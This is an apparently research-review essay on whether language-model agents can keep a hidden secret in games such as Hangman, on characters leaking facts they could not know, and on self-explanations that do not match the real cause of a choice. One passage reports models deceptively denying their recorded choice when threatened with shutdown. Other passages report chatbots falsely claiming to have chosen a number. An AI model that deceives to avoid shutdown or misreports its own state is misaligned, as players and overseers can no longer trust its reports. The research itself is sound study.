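*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a short game with Gemini 3, a Google model from 2025. In Hangman, the host thinks of a secret word and the player guesses it letter by letter. Gemini was the host, and its app displayed a summary of its private reasoning, in which it chose the word GALAXY. It told the player that it had a word in mind and drew six blanks. When the player asked whether there was an A, Gemini said no. GALAXY has two, but by then the word in Gemini's reasoning was JUNGLE.

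Chat software often discards a model's private reasoning at the end of each turn. If it did so here, the only copy of GALAXY was lost, and the conversation available on the next turn mentioned a six-letter word but did not include the word itself. Gemini then picked another word that fitted.

A script may also leave out a character's motive. Suppose Boatman Wang's script says he quarrelled with Boss Yang but not why. A player who asks about the quarrel will assume the reason was settled beforehand, but the agent may make it up while answering.

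### Where an agent could keep a secret

Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, consider where a chatbot could keep a secret during a game. The model's weights are the same for every user and don't change as it plays. The player can read the transcript. The hardware saves intermediate results, but it computes them from the text, so they can't contain a choice the model never put into words. Long-term memory features store facts about users, who can look them up.

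That leaves private reasoning, which can hold a secret if the model writes it there and the software keeps it for later turns. OpenAI now lets developers carry earlier reasoning forward, and newer Claude models retain it by default. Whether a chatbot can keep a secret therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

Shanahan and colleagues described the problem in 2023 using Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions about it. An agent told to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever committing to an object. If the player asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the agent will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues suggested fixing this by having the agent record its choice in a hidden monologue.

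In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2 and so on, 200 times for each number. A model that had a number in mind and answered honestly would say yes to exactly one of the ten, so its ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1. Eleven of the models said no to almost everything, so their totals were below 0.05. But a total near 1 doesn't prove that a model has a number in mind. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 for this range, 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20.

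### Why the public conversation is not enough

Baldelli and colleagues prove that some agents can't play such games properly, however capable the model is. They define a public-only chat agent as one whose reply yₜ at turn t follows

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where Hₜ₋₁ is the public conversation so far, xₜ is the player's new message and π is the agent's probability distribution over replies. The reply may involve chance, but the probabilities depend only on text that the player can also see.

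In a private state interactive task, the agent privately chooses a secret s from a set of possibilities. A fixed rule R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ) then determines the correct reply at every turn. In Hangman, s is the word, and the rule says whether a guessed letter is in it and where. The theorem states that no public-only chat agent can guarantee both of these properties:

- **Public underdetermination:** until the game itself settles the secret, the public conversation is compatible with at least two possibilities.
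- **Hidden-state consistency:** every reply is the correct one for a single, fixed secret.

GALAXY and JUNGLE are enough to show why:

1. After the opening turn, the public conversation contains the rules and six blanks. Both words fit.
2. The player asks whether there is an A. The correct answer is yes if the secret is GALAXY and no if it is JUNGLE.
3. The agent has the same text in front of it in both cases, so it says yes with the same probability, q.
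4. To be certain of answering correctly, it needs q = 1 for GALAXY and q = 0 for JUNGLE. No value of q satisfies both.

Answering at random doesn't help. If the two words are equally likely to be the secret and the agent names the first with probability q, its chance of being correct is ½q + ½(1 − q), which is one half for any q. The agent could answer correctly if it had already written the word in the conversation, but then the word would no longer be secret.

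The proof assumes that the secret can vary from game to game. If training had led a model to choose the same word every time, the word would effectively be stored in its weights, and the model could answer consistently from the public conversation alone. Real models partly do this. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret words, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B named "planet" far more often than any other word.

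### Forking the game

To test agents, Baldelli and colleagues have a program play the guesser for four turns, then copy the game and continue each copy separately. In one copy, the program asks the agent to reveal the secret. In each of the others, it asks whether the secret is one particular candidate, and the agent must answer yes or no. The five candidates are the revealed secret and four others chosen to fit everything said so far. An agent with a fixed secret should confirm the one it revealed and reject the other four.

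They sort failures into four types:

- **Leakage:** the agent gives the secret away before anyone asks for it.
- **Over-confirmation:** it confirms the revealed secret and at least one other candidate.
- **State substitution:** it denies the revealed secret and confirms a different candidate.
- **All denial:** it rejects every candidate.

The researchers used Hangman and a medical training exercise, Diagnosis Simulator, in which the agent has to choose an illness and answer questions about the patient's symptoms. They tested four models from 2025 with several memory designs:

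- **No memory:** the model gets only the public conversation.
- **Search:** software stores information from the conversation and retrieves relevant parts. The table gives the best result from four such systems.
- **All reasoning:** the software keeps all the model's earlier private reasoning.
- **Optional notes:** the model has a private note and decides when to update it.
- **Automatic notes:** the software runs the model a second time after each reply to update the note.

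The note designs had three editing methods, and the table shows results for the one that rewrites the whole note. Each figure is the percentage of 50 games in which the agent passed.

| Task and model | No memory | Search (best of four) | All reasoning | Optional notes | Automatic notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 6 | 94 | 50 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 14 | 82 | 72 | 98 |
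| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 6 | 94 | 12 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 8 | 98 | 78 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 4 | 66 | 46 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 50 | 54 | 50 | 96 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 28 | 82 | 26 | 56 |

The type of failure varied with the model and the task. Without a stored secret, GPT-OSS 120B usually rejected every illness but often confirmed several Hangman words. The timing of the fork made little difference. In Hangman games forked after two, four, six or eight turns, the same model passed 8 to 18 percent of the time without memory and 96 to 98 percent with automatic notes.

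### Why private notes work

A private working memory, one form of private state, is a short text m that the software adds to the prompt at every turn without showing it to the player. The reply now depends on Hₜ₋₁, xₜ and m. The two cases in the proof now differ because m contains GALAXY in one and JUNGLE in the other, so the agent can say yes to the letter A in the first case and no in the second.

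Search doesn't have this effect because it returns what somebody has already said. Baldelli and colleagues report what each design retrieved just before the fork. One agent's automatic note contained the word "puzzle", the guessed letters and the number of lives left. Mem0, one of the search systems, returned records of the user wanting to play Hangman and guess the letters H, B and I. Those records were accurate and relevant, but none contained a secret word.

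Search sometimes helped in Diagnosis Simulator, where Mem0 raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26 to 50 percent. The study doesn't explain the improvement. The model strongly favoured one illness, sarcoidosis, and an agent that repeatedly picks the same illness can pass without having stored its choice.

Notes also fail if the model doesn't write down the secret or if it reveals the secret. Optional notes were usually less reliable than automatic ones. Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness during the diagnosis games, so storing it helped little. Keeping all the reasoning worked well in Hangman but took about ten times as much text as the notes, which were typically under 100 tokens.

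### A stored role and an unstored motive

The theorem doesn't apply to a role in a private prompt. A Werewolf agent receives the words "you are a werewolf" at every turn, so its role is stored, and the agent can keep it secret while answering consistently. Boatman Wang's reason for joining the drug trade is also stored, in his script. If either agent contradicts its prompt, a missing record doesn't explain it.

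Whether the choice was written down affects how an evaluator should interpret a denial. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) also fork games of Twenty Questions, but they make the model write its chosen object in a separate field of every reply. A model that then denies every candidate contradicts its recorded choice, and they count this as deception. None of the three models they tested denied every candidate under neutral rules. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B did so in 42 percent of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 27 percent and GPT-4o in none. In a game with no recorded choice, the same answers would count as all denial, which Baldelli and colleagues attribute to the missing secret.

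A motive missing from the prompt is like the unrecorded word. The agent playing Wang has private text, so it isn't a public-only agent, but the argument still works if Hₜ₋₁ stands for everything in its prompt. If two motives fit all of that text, nothing in it makes one of them Wang's real motive.

The comparison with Hangman is limited because a host must choose a word for the game to work, whereas nobody told the agent to choose a motive. The agent can honestly say that it doesn't know. No fixed rule determines the right reply to a question about a quarrel, either. The experiments also used words, numbers, objects and illnesses, so they don't show how often agents change their motives.

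### Three motives and two branches

Suppose the agent might give any of three explanations for Wang's quarrel with Boss Yang. The motives and probabilities below are made up for this example. An evaluator forks the game into two branches just before the question and asks it once in each. The branches are independent, so the chance that both produce a given motive is the square of that motive's probability.

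| Motive | Probability | Chance that both branches give it |
|---|---|---|
| Yang owed Wang money | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Yang had insulted Wang's son | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Yang wanted Wang to take a dangerous route | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.38 |

The branches agree only 38 percent of the time. The rest of the time, Wang gives two different reasons for the same quarrel, and either would sound sensible to a player who heard only that one.

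Earlier answers can narrow the choice but still leave more than one option. If Wang has already said that he and Yang never had money troubles, the first motive no longer fits. The other two keep their ratio, so their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. The chance of agreement rises to 0.36 + 0.16, or 52 percent.

Agreement between branches doesn't prove that the motive was stored. If the software always selects the most likely next token, identical prompts should produce the debt every time, even though the script contains no debt. If the conversation changes, the answer can change too. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, used this setting in a number-guessing game and asked GPT-4o for its secret number in a side branch after every turn. Its answer changed on 43 percent of turns. They describe this as drift in the model's internal belief,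 but Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the model may never have made a choice to drift from.

Even so, regenerating an answer is a useful first check. Shanahan and colleagues expect made-up answers to vary widely in meaning, while a false answer based on wrong information in the model's weights should stay much the same. If Wang gives a different motive each time, his script probably doesn't supply one.

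### Once the motive has been spoken

Suppose the agent answers that Yang owed Wang money. That answer is now in the transcript, so the agent will probably repeat it the next time someone asks about the quarrel. In Shkolnikov's guessing game, once a choice was in the transcript, later answers were consistent with it in about 99 percent of branches.

If motives behave similarly, an agent asked the same question twice in one game will usually give the same answer, even though answers from separate branches would have agreed only 38 percent of the time. The repetition shows that the agent can use its earlier answer, but it isn't evidence that the debt was in the script. An evaluator therefore has to fork the game before the first answer.

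The invented debt can also influence other players. If Dr. Ling hears about it and later accuses Wang of killing Yang over money, Wang receives her accusation as testimony. An evaluator who looked only at that turn might count the debt as grounded, even though Wang invented it.

In a long game, the scaffolding may leave the original sentence out of a later prompt. The agent then has to choose again and may give a different motive. Both answers are in the complete record, so the other players may decide that Wang is lying when his earlier answer was only missing from his prompt.

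### The Bulls-and-Cows study

A missing secret is easier to detect in a game with strict rules. In Bulls-and-Cows, the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and scores each guess. A score of +1 −3 means one digit is correct and in the right place, and three more are correct but in the wrong places. There are only 27,216 possible numbers, so a program can check which ones still fit after every answer.

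Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026. ChatGPT said each time that it had picked a number. In every game its answers ruled out all 27,216 possibilities, at turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6. In the fourth game, its first six scores left 73685 as the only possible number. The program guessed 73685, and ChatGPT scored it +2. In four of the games, ChatGPT named a number when asked at the end, and each number contradicted most of the scores it had given. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten.

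Five games, all played on one account in one language on one day, can't establish how often this happens. ChatGPT's memory feature was on, so later games could have drawn on earlier ones. A host that had stored a number but was bad at scoring could also have produced these results, and the study didn't fork the games to separate the two explanations.

In simulations, a host without a number contradicts itself by the fifth turn in 79 percent of games if it ignores its earlier answers. It still contradicts itself in 12 percent of games if it takes them into account on 95 percent of turns.

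A host can also avoid every contradiction without having chosen a number. At each turn, it picks one of the numbers that still fit, scores the guess against it and discards it. This is consistent with the theorem, because the answers fit some number in the end even though none was fixed at the start. Players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against this simulated host, the same as against an honest host. A cheating host that always gave whichever answer left the most possible numbers raised the average to 8.37, also without contradicting itself.

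An agent that invents motives can avoid contradicting itself more easily than either host. In the simulations, five guesses typically left only one possible number, but a long conversation about a quarrel may leave dozens of possible reasons for it. Wang could therefore play a whole game without contradicting himself, even if he had no motive until someone asked.

### Commit, score, reveal

Kocakir and Ugurdag propose taking the secret out of the model's hands:

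1. Before the first guess, a server picks a number and a long random string, and stores both where the model can't read them.
2. The server gives the player a hash, a code computed from the number and the string. The hash doesn't reveal the number, but the server can't later substitute another number without the code failing to match.
3. For each guess, a program calculates the score, and the model only reads it out.
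4. At the end, the server reveals the number and the string, and the player's app recomputes the hash to check that they match.

Without the random string, a player could hash all 27,216 numbers and see which one matched. The design should prevent contradictions as long as the model reads out the scores correctly, but the study didn't test it in play.

Only part of this remedy is useful for a murder mystery. A program can't score an answer about a quarrel, and players seldom need proof that the motive existed beforehand. But the designers can choose the motive before play and store it, as Tanaka and colleagues' Werewolf system does with an invented speaking style. A writer should check the motive against the other characters' scripts and add it to Wang's script so that the agent's answer would be grounded. If the agent invents a motive during the game and saves it in a private note, its answers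 will be consistent but no better supported.

### Is "I have picked a number" false?

Kocakir and Ugurdag argue that if a chatbot says it has chosen a particular number but no number is stored anywhere, it is wrong about itself, whether or not it means to mislead. Huang and colleagues call such claims "false promises".

Whether a model's claim to have a word or number in mind is false depends on the software. Gemini's claim was true at first because the word GALAXY was in its reasoning. If the software then discarded that reasoning, the claim stopped being true. OpenAI doesn't document whether ChatGPT Voice keeps private reasoning between turns, so the five games make it likely, but don't prove, that it had no number stored.

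When the player challenged GPT-5.1 in Baldelli and colleagues' Hangman game, it said in its defence that its claim to be thinking of a word "was role-play, not an actual stored state". This is a poor excuse for a host, because the game depends on there being a real word to guess.

The defence is much stronger when the agent is playing a character. If the agent playing Wang says, "I remember exactly why we quarrelled," the "I" is Wang, and the sentence is a claim about his past. The claim may be ungrounded, but it isn't about the language model. If the agent stepped out of character and said that the motive came from its script, it would be making a false statement about itself.

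A false statement of this kind need not be a lie, since there may be no intention to deceive. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all admitted that they had no stored word when the player asked them directly. But the player had urged them to be completely honest and to admit it if they couldn't see the word, so their answers are weak evidence that they had recognised the problem themselves. They had also already answered a guess by then. Kocakir and Ugurdag recommend that a chatbot with nowhere to keep a number say so before the first guess and offer to be the guesser instead.

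## How do facts hidden from a character get into its answers?

Storing a secret in the prompt keeps it fixed, but the model may be speaking for a character who isn't supposed to know it. Suppose a single program plays all the suspects on the Sunshine and gives the model the same complete record of the night every time. A player asks Dr. Ling about the thumping sound in the duct, and the agent answers, correctly, that Secretary Wen was climbing through it, even though nobody has told Ling.

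An access violation is the use of a fact that is true in the game but that the character could not know. ThinkThrice mostly avoids the problem because each agent gets only its own script. Other games and simulations keep a shared record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, and pass it to the model along with everything that was said. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models leave out what their characters missed.

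### Twin scenes

In one of the study's 480 short scenes, Alex says, "The glove is in the church." The scene record includes this sentence and a flag showing that Mira Sen, the model's character, could not hear it. A companion then asks Mira what information she got about the item and its location. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had Mira reply that she heard Alex mention the glove in the church, though Alex wasn't speaking to her directly.

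A model might name the church by luck, so every scene has a twin that changes only the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. Zhang measures net use:

net use = rate of naming the scene's own fact − rate of naming the twin's fact

A made-up example, which counts only places for simplicity, shows how guesses cancel. One agent ignores Alex and guesses, naming the church in 30 percent of its replies and the stairwell in 10 percent. Another repeats Alex's sentence in 70 percent of its replies and guesses at the same rates in the rest.

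| Agent and version | Names its own scene's place | Names the twin's place | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser, church | 30% | 10% | +20 |
| Guesser, stairwell | 10% | 30% | −20 |
| Repeater, church | 79% | 3% | +76 |
| Repeater, stairwell | 73% | 9% | +64 |

The guesser's average is 0 and the repeater's is 70, which is how often the repeater used the hidden sentence. Net use therefore measures how often the hidden sentence was used across a set of replies, but it can't show whether any single reply was a guess.

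In the real scoring, a reply counts as using the scene's own fact if it names either the object or the place. Software searches for 12 objects and 12 places, including synonyms, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on 773 of 782 replies. Zhang also ran versions in which the character could hear or understand the speech. The share of replies that use the fact in those versions, called permitted use, helps identify a model that scores well only because it withholds the fact even when the character knows it.

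### What the characters gave away

In the first study, 11 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) played characters from a video game series in 288 scenes. Net use was 66.7 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 points for English speech the character couldn't hear. It was above 45 points for every model in both cases. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3 percent of replies named the hidden object or place.

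The character used the secret even when the companion didn't ask for it. Net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what was said, 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next.

The second study added actions the character couldn't see and private messages it couldn't read. In its final 96 scenes, all with invented characters, net use averaged 60.7 points. Hidden facts also influenced decisions. When four of the models had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact to favour one place made them 49 to 63 points more likely to choose it. An agent could therefore vote for the right murderer because of a fact its character never learned, without mentioning that fact.

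### Recognising a limit without keeping it

Most of the models had read the scene correctly. In a separate prompt, Zhang asked them whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 were right in at least 87 percent of scenes, while the other, GLM-4.7-Flash, answered every time that the character understood. In the scenes that the models got right, net use was 68.4 points, slightly higher than in the full set. One character added "Something about the parking lot, though" after denying that it had understood a word of a conversation about an envelope.

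Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, found a similar gap in questions about stories. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside and walks to the cashier. Models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 were more than 95 percent accurate on whether characters knew about problems like the mould, but did much worse at predicting what the characters would do next, such as whether Mary would pay for the can or report the mould. *CHARM* reports the same gap for facts remembered from training.

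Asking a character what it knows is a poor test of whether hidden facts affect its answers. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told models playing survey respondents that they had never heard of some obscure but real items, such as psyllium husk. Two models were asked directly whether they knew the items, and both denied it every time. But in a separate rating test with five models, real items with favourable facts on record scored about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than made-up items with similar names.

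Zhang's title comes from psychology, where the "curse of knowledge" is people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they judge what someone else will think. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, describe an experiment in which Vicki leaves her violin in a blue container and her sister moves it to a red one while Vicki is out. Participants who knew where the violin was put the chance that Vicki would look in the red container first at 34 percent, against 23 percent for participants who didn't know. Across seven repeats of the experiment, the effect was less than half as large. The comparison with Zhang's characters is loose, because they announced the secret, whereas people in these studies slightly misjudged what Vicki would do.

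A better explanation may be that the model writes as an author who knows the whole scene. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things the characters don't notice. When Zhang had the models write the character's line as the scene's author instead of as the character, net use was only 6 points lower. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment didn't examine how the models produced their lines.

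### The same boundary in a different layout

Zhang also ran six proprietary models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, on the main scenes of the first study. The first two columns of figures below show net use in those scenes. The last two show net use for unheard speech in the second study's scenes, the third column with that study's prompt format and the fourth with the first study's.

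| Model | Speech not understood | Speech not heard | Second study's format | First study's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

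Five of the six proprietary models rarely revealed the fact when it was hidden from the character, and all six used it in at least 99 percent of replies when the character was allowed to know it. The task is therefore possible, and the five models didn't succeed by always leaving the fact out.

Some models kept the hidden fact out of the character's answers in one prompt format but not in the other. The formats differed in four parts: the general instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene record and the question. For Gemma-4-31B, changing only the layout of the scene record raised net use from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 in a new set of scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, changing only the character description raised it from 9 to 68. Every version of the prompt included the flag marking the character as unable to hear.

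A game designer who tests an agent with one prompt therefore can't assume it will still keep secrets after a routine change to the character descriptions. The results for the proprietary models come from single runs with one type of question, but the two largest increases, for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5, are too big to be noise.

### Whose evidence counts as support?

A character's claim is grounded only if the character's own knowledge supports it. The sentence about the church supports Mira's reply about the glove, but the prompt shows that she couldn't hear that sentence. A careless evaluator would still count the reply as grounded because the sentence is in the model's prompt. Evaluators therefore need to know which parts of the prompt the character had access to.

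Mira also claims in the reply to have heard Alex, which never happened. This gives an invented explanation for how she knows the glove's true location, and an evaluator who checked only the location would miss it.

Using facts hidden from its character can make an agent look more capable. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su et al., 2024) compared conversations between two agents, each with its own private information, to conversations written by a single model that knew everything about both characters. The single model's characters achieved their goals significantly more often, for example when they had to find a mutual friend. In a murder mystery, a score based on solved cases would similarly favor an agent that had read the other suspects' secrets.

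Zhang's scenes are short, come from templates and contain one hidden fact each, always about an object and a place. They don't show how often a model would reveal another character's hidden motive. A twin design could test this by giving Wang a gambling debt in one version and an old insult in the other, then asking Dr. Ling why Wang quarrelled with Boss Yang. The twin would be especially useful because a model can often guess a common motive such as debt. Scoring would be harder, though, since people can describe a motive in many more ways than a place such as a church.

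### Asking the model to hold back

The simplest remedy is to add a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. In the first study's scenes, this rule lowered net use, which had been above 80, by about 20 points. It also lowered permitted use by 9 points.

Letting the models reason before they answered helped some of them. Across seven open-weight models, reasoning lowered net use by 8.5 points for speech the character couldn't hear, but made almost no difference for speech in a language the character couldn't understand. Nearly all of the 8.5-point drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on foreign speech, rising from 63 to 89. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that two people were talking "in a language he doesn't understand", and the character then revealed where the wallet was. With more reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet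 5.5 improved from 26 to 3 points on foreign speech.

Zhang also told the models to list what the character could perceive and understand, then answer from the list. This reduced net use by 64.7 percent on average and hardly affected permitted use. But the method works only if the list is right. Four models, including Gemma-4-31B, kept the hidden facts out of their lists and then revealed almost nothing. GLM-4.7-Flash put the hidden fact in 91 percent of its lists for foreign speech, so answering from the list could not keep it out of those answers.

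A model that filters its own input can also remove information the character should have. In a scene where the character understood Japanese, Qwen3.8-27B reduced the speech to "Casey says something in Japanese", and its permitted use of what was said fell from 86 percent to zero.

### Giving the model only the character's view

The most reliable remedy is to use ordinary software, instead of the model, to separate what a character knows from what is hidden. The game already records what each character can perceive, so the software can replace every hidden event with the part that the character would notice. Zhang calls the result a character view.

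| Hidden fact | Net use with the full record | What the character view contains |
|---|---|---|
| Speech the character can't hear | 74.7 | Nothing |
| Speech in an unknown language | 35.6 | Someone says something in that language |
| An action out of sight | 60.6 | Someone appears to put something away |
| A private message | 72.0 | Someone sends a message |

With the view, average net use fell from 60.7 points to zero, permitted use stayed about the same, and hidden facts no longer affected where characters searched. When Qwen3.5-9B received Mira's view, Mira said, "I haven't received the latest findings yet."

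Deleting hidden events entirely also stopped the leaks, but it removed legitimate clues. For example, a suspect who saw Alex hide something should be able to say so, even without knowing what the object was. In tests with four models, characters reported the visible part of an event in only 32 percent of replies after deletion, compared with 100 percent with the view.

The Werewolf system in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* uses the same principle. Only the game engine stores everyone's roles. Software sends each model a plain-text copy of only what its player may see, so a villager's agent cannot access the werewolves' names, regardless of its prompt.

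A character view is only as accurate as the records used to build it. If the game wrongly lists Dr. Ling as present at a conversation, the software will give her agent every word of it.

### Memory that records who knows what

Long stories need a similar restriction on search, because a search of the whole book can return a chapter that the character wasn't in. In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built ReverieMem, a memory system for characters from novels. It stores each fact with a list of the characters who can know it. A character is on the list if they took part in or witnessed the event, belong to an organisation where the fact is public, or share the general knowledge of the story's world that includes it. The agent can retrieve only the facts whose lists include its character, along with summaries of scenes the character was in.

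The researchers tested it with 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. Each question offers four answers and the option of saying that the character can't answer. In *Dracula*, Dr. Seward should know where his escaped patient went, because he found the man at a deserted house. Seward should decline to say whom his friend Lucy imitated in private, because she recorded that only in her diary.

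| System | Correct when the character could know | Correct refusals | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 63.8 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| BookWorld, the best earlier system | 41.6 | 35.5 | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem without restrictions on who knows what | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |

The combined score is a weighted harmonic mean, so a system can't make up for poor refusals by answering other questions well. Ordinary search does badly because it finds the right passage without checking whether the character could have read it.

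The comparison gives ReverieMem an advantage, because its own judgements about who knows a fact also determine when a refusal counts as correct. All the systems used GPT-5 mini. Tang and colleagues did their own checking of the questions and left detective plots for future work.

ReverieMem can store the cause of an event with the event, but it keeps a single list of which characters know about them. If Dr. Ling saw Wang quarrel with Boss Yang, her agent might also receive Wang's private reason for the quarrel. A murder mystery would need a separate list of who knows the motive.

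### Secrets the character has to know

Filtering can't help with a fact that the character knows but must hide. The prompt for the murderer's agent has to include the murder, so the model must keep it out of the answers.

Holtzman and West (2026) in *Can You Keep a Secret?* gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in a story, but it often influenced the story's subject. When the secret was "violin", one model wrote about an elegant stringed instrument. A second model read two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret. For five of the seven writing models, it chose correctly 64 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

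Stronger instructions to avoid the subject made most models write conspicuously about something else. A model told to hide "patience" wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds away in his car.

Zhang's scoring counts only named objects and places, so a net use near zero doesn't rule out this kind of hint. But a suspect's one-sentence alibi has much less room for hints than a story. When Holtzman and West asked for short jokes instead, the secret word had no detectable effect, partly because several models told the same few jokes whatever the word was.

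## When an agent explains its own move, is the stated reason the real one?

Suppose the agent playing Boatman Wang votes for Dr. Ling, and another player asks why. The agent replies that Ling changed her story about the medical room. If she did, the claim about her is grounded, but the change may not have influenced the vote.

The writers decided why Wang joined the drug trade, and an evaluator can look for the reason in the script. The script can't explain why the model voted for "Dr. Ling", because the model made that choice itself during the game. The explanation depends on the computation that turned the prompt into her name. Her changed story may have affected the vote, but so may the order of names on the ballot or the random draw that picks each token.

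Shkolnikov borrows a distinction from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Some reasons only rationalize an act, meaning they make it look sensible, but the reason someone acted must also have caused the act. Wang is fictional, so his reasons are whatever the writers gave him. The model's vote is a real event, so it has causes, whether or not anyone can find them.

In Werewolf, an agent's private note is a better guide to its plan than anything it tells the other players, but even the note doesn't establish what made the model name a particular player.

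### Stockings and photographs

"Confabulation" was a clinical term before AI researchers adopted it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who give coherent, confident but false explanations of their own behaviour. The patients believe these explanations, so they aren't lying.

Healthy people do something similar. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that nobody mentioned position and that people instead described differences they thought they had noticed between the stockings.

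Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people explain their own responses, they use everyday theories about behaviour to judge what would plausibly cause them. The explanation people give is correct if the theory happens to be correct. An onlooker with the same theories would give much the same explanation, and Nisbett and Wilson took this similarity as evidence for their view.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that their review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. It also argued that the comparison with onlookers was confounded. An onlooker can guess a cause that the participant really does know, so agreement between the two doesn't show how the participant arrived at the answer.

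In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) caught people explaining choices they had not made. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes how a researcher showed each participant two photographs of women, and the participant picked the more attractive one. On some trials the researcher secretly swapped the photographs, so the participant received the rejected one and then had to explain choosing it.

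Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps as they happened. In the other cases, they justified a choice they had never made. If a participant praised earrings that only the rejected woman wore, the earrings could not have caused the choice. The British Psychological Society reported that explanations of swapped and real choices did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Interviews afterwards suggested that participants weren't just too embarrassed to point out the swap.

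The researchers call this effect choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) thought Nisbett and Wilson's research had no successor, and in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* they present choice blindness as a way to continue it. The important result for judging explanations is that people sounded just as convincing when their reasons could not have been the real ones.

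### Explaining a random choice

Shkolnikov ran a comparable test on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options, with an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The test program wrote that reply, so every run reached this point with the same text and internal state. When the program then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

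In other runs, the prompt also stated that the secret choice was number 8, and the models then gave that option about 99.9 percent of the answer probability. When asked for the value listed beside the number, they were right in all 160 cases.

The program also asked the model why it had chosen its option. When random sampling had picked the option and the program had added it to the transcript, the model's explanation fit that option. When the prompt had supplied both a choice and a reason ("You chose it because it is an even-numbered option"), the model gave that reason. Shkolnikov reports no percentages for the explanations.

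Suppose sampling picks 7 in one run and 3 in another. The model's stated reason might be that 7 is lucky, or that 3 is a pleasantly small number. Neither reason can explain why the runs differed, because the difference came from the random draw. At most, the idea that 7 is lucky may have made 7 more likely in every run.

The supplied reason did not cause the choice either, because Shkolnikov wrote both into the prompt, much as a mystery writer gives Wang an act and a motive. The model's correct answer shows that it could use the text in its prompt, which is what an evaluator wants from an agent describing its character's past. The answer is not evidence that the model can find the cause of its own moves.

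Sampling can even pick an option that the model rated lower. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models read an equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions about it. The sampling settings usually made the false answer impossible, but left it possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, sometimes even though the model had rated the true answer higher.

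An agent could vote for Dr. Ling in the same way even if the model had rated Mate Zhang more likely to be the murderer. If a player then asked why, the agent would find its vote for Ling in the transcript and would probably defend it.

### Telling a model that it preferred the other answer

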